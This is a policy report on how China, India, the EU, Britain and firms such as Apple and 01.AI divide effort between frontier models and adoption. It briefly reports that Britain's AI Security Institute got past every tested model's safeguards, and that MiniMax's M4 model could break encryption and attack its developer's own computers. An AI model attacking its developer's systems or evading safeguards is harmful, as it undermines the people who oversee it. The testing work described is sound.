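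Government purchasing adds to the pressure. Charles Sun of Yale, another DigiChina contributor, reports that the Finance Ministry has proposed a 20% discount for domestic products when officials compare bids. A Chinese bid of 1.2 million yuan would then count as 960,000 and beat a foreign bid of 1 million. Some data centers that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half. Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, adapted its models to Chinese chips before the Five-Year Plan was final because public-sector customers expect it in practice.

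State firms are customers too. State Grid, which runs the power network in most of the country, planned to spend 6.8 billion yuan on about 8,500 robots in 2026, or about 800,000 yuan per robot, according to the Chinese outlet Jiemian, as relayed by Observatory Agent Phenomenology. The plan included about 5,000 robot dogs for inspecting substations and power lines.

Regulators can also speed up adoption by changing the law. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in the DigiChina collection that driverless cars stay in the laboratory until somebody settles the rules on liability and insurance. Chinese regulators created experimental zones and wrote the rules as they went. Robotaxis now run in more than 20 Chinese cities, while American companies had permission for commercial service in only six.

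Sheehan nevertheless doubts that AI Plus will achieve much, mainly because less money is available. Government revenue fell from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, largely because local governments earn less from selling land. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Many investors lost trust in the government during its crackdown on technology companies. AI is also harder to adopt than the services that Internet Plus promoted. A restaurant could start taking mobile payments in an afternoon, but a factory has to reorganize production around AI. State-owned companies, which are the easiest for the Party to direct, are often short of technical talent.

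The strongest arguments he sees against his own view are that the richest cities still have money and that the plan gives officials political cover to experiment and fail. He disagrees with Ding's view that China is bad at diffusion, because Chinese companies have spent 20 years moving into more advanced industries by adopting technology. If AI spreads quickly in China, he expects the cause to be entrepreneurs, cheaper technology or an economic recovery.

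### Did China choose applications while America chose AGI?

Sheehan bases his case that Beijing chose applications on how the Party allocates resources. AI Plus will probably be the Party's largest effort in the coming years to direct scarce money, chips, talent and official attention, and the Party has aimed it at applications. He can't rule out a secret AGI project.

Chan looked for signs that China's government was racing to AGI. He reasoned that a government doing so would import as many advanced American chips as it could, take over data centers from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent to pool their computing power, and stop Chinese companies from giving away their best models. In February 2026 he found none of these signs.

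His evidence on pooling is the most convincing. China is building a national computing network, but Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in the DigiChina collection that its purpose is to send work to data centers with spare capacity. That suits many small jobs. Training a frontier model requires a huge number of chips working closely together, so a government rushing to build one would concentrate its chips.

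The evidence on chip imports is more ambiguous. Beijing limited purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip to protect Chinese chipmakers, even after Washington relaxed its own restrictions. A government that didn't care about AGI might do this, but so might one that expected a long race and wanted its own supply of chips.

The evidence from open models has weakened since Chan wrote. In July, *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on AI technology. Chinese laboratory leaders said that summer that nobody in government had pressed them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). By December, MiniMax and DeepSeek were delaying the release of their best models' parameters, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*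 (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The companies cited security, so the delays are weak evidence of a race.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) makes the most developed case for the opposing view, that Beijing never chose between AGI and diffusion and is combining them. In this account, frontier breakthroughs give the state control over general intelligence, while diffusion provides commercial value and keeps the Party popular. The paper is right that Beijing is combining the two, since AI Plus promotes both agents and chips. But calling AGI "central" overstates its role, because the State Council left it out of AI Plus, and seven months later the government gave it one clause in the Five-Year Plan.

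Several Chinese AI companies, by contrast, are openly pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI." Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu, says the company exists to find out what AGI is. Yang Zhilin named Moonshot after his ambition to reach it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went furthest in a 2025 speech, calling AGI a starting point and predicting a superintelligence capable of "iterative self-improvement," a process that Aschenbrenner expects and doomers fear.

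Some of them don't see applications and AGI as alternatives. Zhang imagines a model with "hands and feet" that acts in the world, observes the results and learns from them, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. If he is right, putting AI into robots and factories is a route to AGI as well as a use of existing models.

The usual contrast is therefore between China's government and America's companies. The two governments look more alike. Chorzempa points out that both governments' AI plans call for faster development and wider adoption, and both support open models. Executives in both countries talk about AGI, although Chan notes that Chinese executives rarely predict it within a few years.

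Chinese AI leaders also tend to think coming second is acceptable. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent, argued at a Beijing conference that once somebody proves a technical path, Chinese teams can copy it quickly and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. This belief makes a strategy of adoption and fast following reasonable, but following quickly won't help if the first superintelligence gives its owner a permanent lead.

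### How far behind are Chinese models?

In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores collected by the firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap at two or three months in 2026, down from 12 to 14 months.

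A three-month gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that China has settled for applying AI. But the gap is wider in some areas, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind. The comparison also leaves out models that American companies haven't released. Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure from employees who reportedly think such models are becoming too powerful to launch safely.

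Chinese companies may also owe some of their progress to distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of usually stronger American ones. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 and of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot didn't respond to requests for comment. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan says he thinks distillation explains only part of the progress, because Chinese laboratories publish real innovations that American AI leaders recognize.

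### How far did chip shortages force the choice?

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in 2022, and Chinese companies have had to use computing power sparingly since. "We don't have the luxury to just scale up the compute," Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at Davos. She claimed that Moonshot had built a model comparable to its rivals' with 1% of their resources.

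One way to run a model on far fewer chips is quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, but only half a terabyte at 4 bits. Chan reports that Moonshot built quantization into training, so its model works well at 4 bits from the start. Models that are cheaper to run are also easier to spread, so the chip shortage has helped the government's adoption plan in at least one respect.

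The shortage doesn't explain why the government preferred adoption. Internet Plus followed much the same pattern in 2015, seven years before the restrictions, and Beijing also turned down chips it could have bought. American Affairs argues that Americans should consider that China's emphasis on diffusion may be a sincere choice, and these two facts support that view.

The laboratories have had much less choice. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and that this gap is expected to grow to 12 months or more if the company loses all access to overseas computing power. Losing that access would be less of a threat to a company that had chosen to concentrate on applications.

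Suppose each new Moonshot model is three months behind the best American model at release, and American progress is steady. With six months between releases, Moonshot is nine months behind just before its next model appears, and six months behind on average. With 12 months between releases, it falls as far as 15 months behind, and averages nine. Chinese companies release models at different times, so the country as a whole would fall behind by less. The calculation also assumes that new models would still be only three months behind at release, which is optimistic for a company with fewer chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that the gap could reach nine months.

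So far the gap has shrunk while the restrictions have grown. That could mean efficiency can replace chips, or that Chinese companies have depended on foreign data centers and distillation, which Washington is now trying to stop them from using. If Chinese companies are still keeping up in 2027, the first explanation will look much stronger.

### Which country uses AI more?

CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* collected three comparisons of AI use in China and the United States, with conflicting results. China might be expected to use AI more if it chose to focus on applications.

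| Source and date | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organizations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Use of AI for work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The software company SAS and the research firm Coleman Parkes surveyed 1,600 decision-makers around the world. Asking executives whether their organization uses generative AI favours countries where experimenting is fashionable, because they can truthfully say yes if one department has tried it. In the same survey, the United States was slightly ahead in full implementation.

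McKinsey's survey had 1,491 respondents in 101 countries, so its samples for single regions were probably small. CSIS describes the 56% and 57% as shares of organizations, but they look more like shares of respondents. In Greater China, 25% of respondents used AI only for work and 31% used it both at work and privately, which adds up to 56%. In North America, the figures were 15% and 42%, which add up to 57%.

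Microsoft estimated AI use from data its own products collect, rather than by asking people, and adjusted for device ownership and internet access. Its data probably capture less of the use in China, where many people use domestic apps on their phones. By its figures, China still has about 150 million users, compared with 58 million in America, because China's population is much larger.

None of these surveys shows a clear Chinese lead, and all three were conducted too early to reflect AI Plus. China is far ahead in factory robots, with about 2,027,000 in operation in 2024 compared with 394,000 in the United States. But it also has many more factory workers, and many industrial robots repeat a fixed movement without any AI.

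National comparisons are also becoming harder to interpret because companies use models from other countries. Airbnb, an American company, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, so its adoption of AI is partly a success for Alibaba.

### Do "boomer" and "doomer" fit China?

Chorzempa compares the Five-Year Plan's constant calls to "accelerate" with the Trump administration's preference for accelerationists over supposed doomers. But American boomers usually want little government regulation, whereas China's internet regulator blocked the wide release of chatbots for the first eight months of 2023 and then made companies wait months for approval. Sheehan says the regulator was mainly worried about controlling online speech. It began to relax the approval process in 2024.

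Chinese officials also take some of the doomers' concerns seriously. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (CNA, 2026) reports that they mostly see AI as powerful but governable. AsiaOne's version of the report (2026) adds that they have been preparing for some of the loss-of-control risks that Anthropic's researchers warn about. The Five-Year Plan includes monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Much of the practical work concerns more ordinary failures. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led test that covers data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

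A new opinion from the Supreme People's Court makes a company that provides generative AI software liable only if it was at fault, according to *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026). Official commentary adds that the company's duty of care grows as the software becomes more autonomous. The court's standard is stricter for AI in a physical body, such as a robot.

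Chinese companies have published little about the safety of their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine had results by the day of release. The companies may have run other tests without publishing the results, and many of the 857 models were presumably minor versions.

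This began to change in late 2026. DeepSeek published a policy for managing systemic risks, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Ma reports that MiniMax found its new M4 model could break some published encryption schemes and attack the company's own computers. MiniMax left some abilities out of the public version and offered them only to a few approved Chinese research institutions. Neither company has said it will stop building more capable models, so "safety-minded" describes them, like Anthropic, better than "doomer" does.

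Job losses may be the concern most likely to slow AI Plus. Taxi drivers in Wuhan have protested against Baidu's robotaxis, and Sheehan had heard that the planning commission was increasingly worried about unemployment. The State Council told officials to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards work that creates jobs. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer suggests that China could be the first country to face these problems nationwide because it is trying to spread AI so quickly.

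## India, the European Union and Britain: national strategies outside the two leading powers

India, the European Union and Britain can't match what American or even Chinese companies spend on frontier models. India's national AI programme has about $1.25 billion for five years, and the four largest American data center builders planned to spend that much every 15 hours in 2026. Governments in this position have to divide a small budget among computers, their own models and wider use of other people's models, and all three have tried to do some of each.

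### Sovereign AI

Besides growth and safety, these governments want what they call sovereignty. Sovereign AI is AI that a country can keep using, inspecting and controlling without permission from a foreign government or company. Sovereignty is a matter of degree, because a country can own the data center and the model but still have to import the chips.

The fear of being cut off has some basis. In July 2025 Microsoft stopped serving Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of EU sanctions, and Nayara's staff lost their email until the company went to court. In *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of India's Economic Survey of January 2026, economists at the finance ministry also warn that the owner of a proprietary model can change how the model behaves without telling users, and that governments can use access to AI as a bargaining tool,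 as they already do with critical minerals. But the economists call complete self-sufficiency neither feasible nor efficient.

A government that wants sovereignty may favour scaling and aim for a national frontier model, or favour application and use small models that run on its own computers. Sovereignty can conflict with growth when the best available model is foreign.

### India: advice to build small models

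Economists at India's finance ministry advise against chasing frontier models. Money, advanced chips, electricity and water are scarce in India, and data centers compete with households and factories for power and water. The economists would rather spend on small models for particular jobs, which can run on phones and ordinary computers. Their examples range from AI-based farm networks that have helped 1.8 million farmers find markets and prices to a pilot that monitored teaching in 18 classrooms.

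To test the alternative, the economists simulated ten years of growth in India's data centers. Operators were short of finance at first, then spent most of the period waiting for chips. With cheaper finance and domestic demand growing by 32% a year instead of 24%, operators got funding two quarters sooner but still had to wait for chips. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, which include minimum delivery times and some randomness in who gets chips. The economists call the exercise a stress test, not a forecast.

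Nandan Nilekani co-founded the software company Infosys and led the creation of Aadhaar, India's digital identity system. He had already made the case more bluntly at a Meta event in Bengaluru in October 2024, where he said India should leave building another large language model to Silicon Valley companies with billions to spend. He said Indians could use those companies' models to generate training data, then quickly build small models for their own needs.

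Small models take much less compute to train. By the 6ND rule, training a model with 3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, less than a three-hundredth of the compute needed to train one with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller model takes up 1.5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

But some kinds of "small model" do little for sovereignty. Vision IAS's *Small Models May Be Right, But…* (2026) lists several kinds, including a model purpose-built from Indian data, a version of Meta's Llama adapted to Hindi legal questions, and a compressed copy of a larger model. The last two start from somebody else's large model, as does Nilekani's plan.

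Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, replied in January 2025 that Nilekani was wrong to steer Indians away from learning to train models, and that India should both train models and apply them. The finance ministry's economists partly agree. They argue that much of the necessary skill is never written down, so people learn it only by building models, and that what India learns from its current attempts at large models will help with small ones. They also call passive consumption "the riskiest position of all."

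The value of a national model as insurance depends on the alternatives. Suppose India has a 5% chance each year of losing access to foreign models, and losing access would cost 200 billion rupees. The expected loss is 10 billion rupees a year, so a national model that prevents this loss for 5 billion a year is worth having. If Indian companies can avoid 80% of the damage by switching to open-weight models they have already downloaded, the expected loss falls to 2 billion, and the national model costs more than it saves. Nilekani's position therefore looks best while other countries keep releasing good open-weight models. Chinese companies make the best ones, and two of these companies had begun delaying releases by December 2026.

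### Where India's money goes

The government's main programme, the IndiaAI Mission, doesn't follow the economists' advice very closely. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees over five years. According to Elets eGov's *IndiaAI Mission*, 44% of the budget is for computing power and 19% is for an innovation centre whose work includes developing Indian foundation models (large models that others can adapt). Applications get under 7% and skills training under 9%.

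India's government promised at least 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models, in PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. By December 2025 it was offering more than 38,000 at a subsidised 65 rupees an hour, well under a dollar, according to its Press Information Bureau. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) finds that much of the spending so far has gone on these subsidies, whose recipients include Indian model builders such as Sarvam and BharatGen, and that most other parts of the mission seem to get little.

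The results fall between the two positions. In February 2026 Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, too big for a phone but much smaller than the largest frontier models. Sarvam's focus on Indian languages fits one part of the economists' advice.

The government has also funded the mission slowly. Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget* reports that it cut the first year's budget from 5.5 billion rupees to 1.7 billion, then allocated 20 billion for 2025-26. Even if officials spent all of that, they would have used only about a fifth of the mission's five-year budget after two years. The 2026 budget added a 21-year tax holiday for the largest cloud companies if they build data centers in India. That should ease the shortage of computing power, but foreign companies will own much of the new capacity.

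### The European Union: a plan for use

The EU has separate plans for using AI and for scaling it. The plan for using it is the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), published when only 13.5% of European businesses used AI. The Commission, the EU's executive, wants companies and public bodies to adopt an "AI first" policy, which means considering AI whenever they have a problem to solve. It set aside about €1 billion from existing programmes for the strategy. According to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Adoption Bet*, this money is meant to cover ten industries and the public sector.

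The Commission plans screening centres where doctors test AI tools for detecting cancer and heart disease, and projects that take AI-powered robots from the laboratory to the factory. It is also turning more than 250 local digital advice hubs into "Experience Centres for AI" for smaller firms, much like the field services that Ding recommends for the United States. The €1 billion budget is small for these plans. Split equally among Europe's 2.2 million manufacturing enterprises, it would give each about €450.

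Even this plan includes some scaling. The Commission promises competitions to develop open frontier models, with free use of public supercomputers. It says that advances in memory, reasoning and autonomy are "paving the way towards Artificial General Intelligence", a goal that China's State Council left out of AI Plus.

The Commission also wants organisations to choose European AI products, which could slow adoption. A machine-tool maker that wants good results quickly will pick the best model for the job, which is probably American.

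### The European Union: a plan for scale

The second plan is to build AI gigafactories, data centers large enough to train frontier models. They would be much bigger than the EU's 19 existing "AI factories", a €2.6 billion network attached to public supercomputers. In 2025 the Commission planned to raise €20 billion for four or five gigafactories, according to Euronews' *Most interest in AI gigafactory builds is European, Commission says* (2025).

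By July 2026, when the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, invited bids, the plan had grown to seven sites. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (2026) gives an expected cost of about €30 billion, with €10 billion from governments and the rest from private investors. The total cost is about a twentieth of what the four largest American builders planned to spend in 2026 alone.

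Most of the money isn't certain. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU promises to buy computing time rather than pay for construction. Its purchases would be worth up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating countries have to contribute at least as much. The builders have to raise the money first, knowing that public customers will eventually cover part of it. Only €1 billion of EU money is firm, and another €4 billion depends on the EU budget after 2027. With matching national contributions, firm public money is roughly €2 billion, or 7% of the total. France quickly pledged €100 million for a site on its territory, Agence Europe reported.

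The tender soon fell behind schedule. Bids were due on 12 November, but three weeks earlier Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that none had arrived and that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December. In November EuroHPC postponed one of the tender's two lots again, to 4 February 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Companies often submit large bids at the last minute, so the lack of bids in October proves little. The second delay is more worrying, because EuroHPC granted it to give governments time to approve their contributions. The Commission had hoped the sites would be running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

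It is also unclear how sovereign the gigafactories would be. The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American chip companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to secure hardware. European demand might not fill the buildings at first, so American cloud companies may be the main early customers, and the services they sell from these sites may not have to meet the sovereignty conditions. In March, the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 European AI companies, asked officials to protect sovereignty when choosing the winners, in *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026).

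Open Future's more basic objection is that the Commission assumes European companies and researchers will need computing facilities of this kind and size. If they mostly adapt small models, as India's economists recommend for India, others will use much of the capacity.

### Britain: an opportunities plan and a testing institute

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, helped organise the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park for a Conservative prime minister, and in January 2025 he wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for a Labour one. He recommended a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030 and "AI growth zones", where data centres get planning permission and electricity faster. For public services he proposed "Scan, Pilot, Scale", in which officials look for useful tools, test them quickly and spread the ones that work. He also wanted a new unit to support British AI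 companies, so that Britain would make AI as well as use it.

The government accepted nearly all of his 50 recommendations. Its June 2025 spending review provided £2 billion, including more than £1 billion for computing power and up to £500 million for the new Sovereign AI Unit. In January 2026 it reported that it had completed 38 of the 50 actions, counting a small administrative step the same as a supercomputer.

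The British state doesn't build frontier models, but since 2023 it has employed researchers at the AI Security Institute to test other developers' models, often before release. The institute has a budget of about £66 million a year. Its staff give a model increasingly difficult tasks, such as breaking into a computer system or planning laboratory work, and separately try to get around its safeguards. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the institute reported that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from under 9% in late 2023. It had also found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but this took more than seven hours for one model, compared with about ten minutes for a model released six months earlier.

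Companies cooperate voluntarily, and the institute can't stop a release. Labour had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but repeatedly put off the bill. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and said the institute would not work on bias or free speech. This was a loss for what Gage calls the AI Ethics faction, but little changed for people who fear catastrophe, because the institute kept its work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The institute gives Britain some influence that its own models couldn't. For example, India's economists recommend it as a partner for joint testing.

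The three budgets have something in common, although their categories don't match exactly.

| | Computing power | Model building | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 45.6 billion rupees | 19.7 billion rupees for the innovation centre | 15.7 billion rupees for applications and skills |
| European Union | €2.6 billion for AI factories, plus €1 billion of firm EU money for gigafactories | Competitions with free supercomputer time | About €1 billion, part of it for developing models |
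| Britain | More than £1 billion | Up to £500 million to support British companies | Mostly within departments' ordinary budgets |

All three governments talk a great deal about adoption but have earmarked more money for computers than for adoption. The table overstates the difference, because start-ups building applications also use subsidised chips, and a hospital may pay for AI software out of its normal budget. But computers also appeal to politicians who want sovereignty, because a government can count them and keep them on its own soil.

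### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The declarations from four international summits show how official attention moved from catastrophic risk to adoption.

| Summit | On catastrophic risk | On adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | General hopes for health, education and other public goods |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers agree to work on thresholds for severe risks | Innovation and inclusion become goals alongside safety |
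| Paris, February 2025 | No warning of catastrophe, only a general call for safe and trustworthy AI | Wider access, jobs and sustainable energy use |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | No warning of catastrophe, only voluntary work on secure and trustworthy AI | The main subject, with a charter on spreading access to AI |

Companies' promises changed in the same way. In Seoul, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, promised to define the level at which risks become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. In New Delhi, leading companies promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages.

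The host countries' aims explain part of this. Britain wanted to lead on frontier safety and invited 28 countries, including China and the United States. India wanted to speak for poorer countries, and more than 80 governments signed its declaration. Most of the signatories have no company training frontier models, so they can do little about the risks created in California or Beijing, but they can ask for cheaper access to AI.

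In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The United States refused to sign the declaration. Britain also refused, but its government objected that the text said too little about national security and was vague about global governance. Both countries signed the New Delhi declaration, whose commitments were voluntary.

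One lasting product of the Bletchley summit is an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, which the participants commissioned. A team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the report's second edition shortly before the New Delhi summit.

### How much influence the American camps have abroad

People who fear an AI catastrophe have had more success abroad in getting institutions and rules than in getting funding. Britain has a capable testing institute, and the EU's AI Act places extra duties on models above a threshold of training compute. India's economists cite Bengio and want to require developers to publish safety test results, yet the IndiaAI Mission sets aside only 0.2% of its budget, about $2.5 million, for "Safe & Trusted AI". None of the three governments has tried to limit the growth of frontier capabilities, and the EU is trying to train frontier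 models of its own.

Boomers would want the spending on computers, but they deserve little credit for it. The Commission justifies gigafactories mainly by citing Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Vance's insistence that America would lead in AI probably strengthened that argument.

India's economists also want a council to sort uses of AI into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer", so that companies don't replace workers faster than those workers can find other jobs. This kind of restraint fits neither camp's position. Boomers would object to the delay, while most doomers worry about the training of more capable models, which the council would not restrict.

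## Apple, 01.AI and Safe Superintelligence: three corporate choices

Companies, like governments, have to decide whether to train their own models or rely on somebody else's. Apple could afford to train a frontier model, but it built its new assistant on Google's. 01.AI, a Chinese start-up that had set out to build AGI, stopped training models and now sells business software that runs on other companies' models. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, has raised billions of dollars without releasing anything.

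### Apple builds on Google's Gemini

Apple trained its own models for Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features it announced in June 2024. One had about 3 billion parameters and ran on the iPhone. A larger one ran on servers called Private Cloud Compute, which Apple says it designed so that not even its own staff can read users' requests. These models could summarise an email or tidy up a paragraph. Apple had also promised a new version of its voice assistant, Siri, that could find things in a user's messages and act inside apps, but it couldn't get this to work reliably.

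In March 2025, Apple postponed the new Siri, which it had already advertised. In June, Craig Federighi, the head of software, said the first design hadn't reached the quality customers expected. A year later, Mike Rockwell, who had taken over Siri, was still explaining the delay, according to *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* (Christoffel, 2026).

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next models on Google's Gemini. Apple said it had found, after careful evaluation, that Google's technology was the most capable foundation. The companies didn't disclose the price, but Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year for a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, eight times as many as Apple's own server model.

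Apple presented the result, called Siri AI, in June 2026 and released it on 14 September, more than two years after first promising a better Siri. *Gemini-Powered Siri* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that it isn't available in the European Union. Apple built Siri AI's models, five by Pritchard's count, from Gemini, and runs them on its devices and on Private Cloud Compute. When Federighi said that "the amount of Google Assistant we use is none," as quoted in MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), he meant that Apple uses neither Google's assistant nor the Gemini models that Google offers its own customers. Apple therefore adapts and runs the models itself, but leaves the most expensive step, training a frontier model from scratch, to Google.

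Apple's capital spending, which covers shops and factory equipment as well as data centers, was about $12.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Amazon planned to spend about 17 times as much in 2026. Apple had the money to do more, since it spent about $90 billion buying back its own shares in fiscal 2025.

MacDailyNews' *Apple could be the biggest winner in AI. Here's why* (2026), an opinion piece on a site for Apple enthusiasts, argues that the company can come out ahead without necessarily developing cutting-edge models. This is plausible if several companies keep offering models of similar quality, because Apple can choose among them and its customers already have the devices on which they will use AI. It is much less plausible if one company pulls far ahead and keeps its best model for its own products. Google would have a reason to do this because its Android software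 competes with the iPhone.

Gulf News' *Apple bets on AI again* calls Apple's approach slower and more cautious than its rivals'. This caution seems to be about money and product quality. Apple didn't justify the agreement by predicting AGI or catastrophe, so the labels "boomer" and "doomer" don't help explain it.

### 01.AI gives up the largest models

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's Chinese business, founded 01.AI in 2023. In May 2024 the company was training a model that he hoped would challenge GPT-5, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, according to China Daily's *Artificial intelligence firm claims advances in sight*. In October he told TMTPost (2024) that financing and chips "will not be a problem" for China's six leading model start-ups if they had enough talent and determination, although he expected the cost to reduce the number of competitors. KrASIA reported, without naming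 them, that two of the six had by then cut back pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training.

Lee changed course within two months. In mid-December 01.AI told its pre-training and infrastructure teams that it was reassigning them, and on 2 January 2025 it announced a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business, one of its investors. Many of the people who had trained its largest models moved to Alibaba. Yicai Global's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team* cites sources who said the two companies had agreed on a price for about 60 staff, but Lee denied selling the team.

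Kai-Fu Lee explained his reasoning in an interview on 7 January, which KrASIA published in English as *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*. He said that only technology giants could afford to train the largest models and that start-ups had to "carefully allocate every dollar." 01.AI's revenue in 2024 was a little over 100 million yuan, or about $14 million. Sam Altman had put the cost of training GPT-4, by then an old model, at more than $100 million.

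Lee said his decision didn't come from doubt about scaling laws, although he also mentioned diminishing returns. He thought very large models were valuable as "teacher models" to distill into smaller ones. Alibaba would train these, and 01.AI would train small, fast models for particular industries. His application-focused strategy therefore depended on somebody else continuing to scale. He also thought that models with only three or four billion parameters weren't good enough for many business uses, which is a warning for those in India who hope to rely on models of that size.

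The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* attributes Lee's retreat from model building to DeepSeek, whose free open-weight models made it hard to recover the cost of training. The dates only partly fit this account, because Lee had reorganised his teams before DeepSeek released its two most influential models, V3 in late December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek does explain his next change of plan. That January he still planned to train models up to the size of Yi-Lightning, 01.AI's best model at the time, but he soon turned to DeepSeek's models instead. He told The Decoder that OpenAI and Anthropic were watching their "house of cards" fall because someone had built "an equally good house for free."

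By mid-2026, 01.AI had stopped building foundation models. It adapts open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and sells them with software that organises a customer's scattered data so that executives can ask questions about it. The software runs on the customer's own computers. 01.AI has about 240 employees, does roughly half its business outside China and plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in 2027.

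Lee was right about what 01.AI could afford but too pessimistic about other start-ups. Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek all kept training large models. Zhipu and MiniMax have already listed in Hong Kong, and Moonshot plans to do so at a valuation of $30 billion, whereas investors valued 01.AI at $1 billion when it was building models. But Zhipu and MiniMax reported losses of several times their revenue before they listed. A start-up can evidently train large models if its investors will cover such losses for years, and Lee had concluded that his wouldn't.

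### When owning a model becomes cheaper

A simple calculation shows why the number of users matters so much. Suppose that a company can train a model for a fixed cost F and answer each request on its own servers for c. Alternatively, it can pay a supplier a fee of p per request. Owning the model is cheaper if the number of requests n over the model's useful life satisfies

n > F / (p − c)

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any company's costs. Training costs $1 billion, including staff and failed experiments, and the model stays competitive for a year. The supplier charges 1 cent per request, and the company could answer one itself for 0.4 cents. Using its own model saves the company 0.6 cents per request, so it needs about 167 billion requests to recover the training cost. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption.

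| Assumption | Requests needed | Requests per day |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 167 billion | 457 million |
| The model stays competitive for only six months | 167 billion | 913 million |
| The supplier cuts its fee to 0.5 cents | 1 trillion | 2.7 billion |
| Training costs $100 million | 16.7 billion | 46 million |

A business software company whose customers send 20 million requests a day would pay the supplier $73 million a year. With its own $1 billion model, it would spend about $1.03 billion, and even the $100 million model would cost more than the supplier's fees. Open-weight models strengthen the case for using someone else's model. A company that downloads one pays only to run it, so p equals c and no number of requests can justify training an equivalent. This is essentially 01.AI's position.

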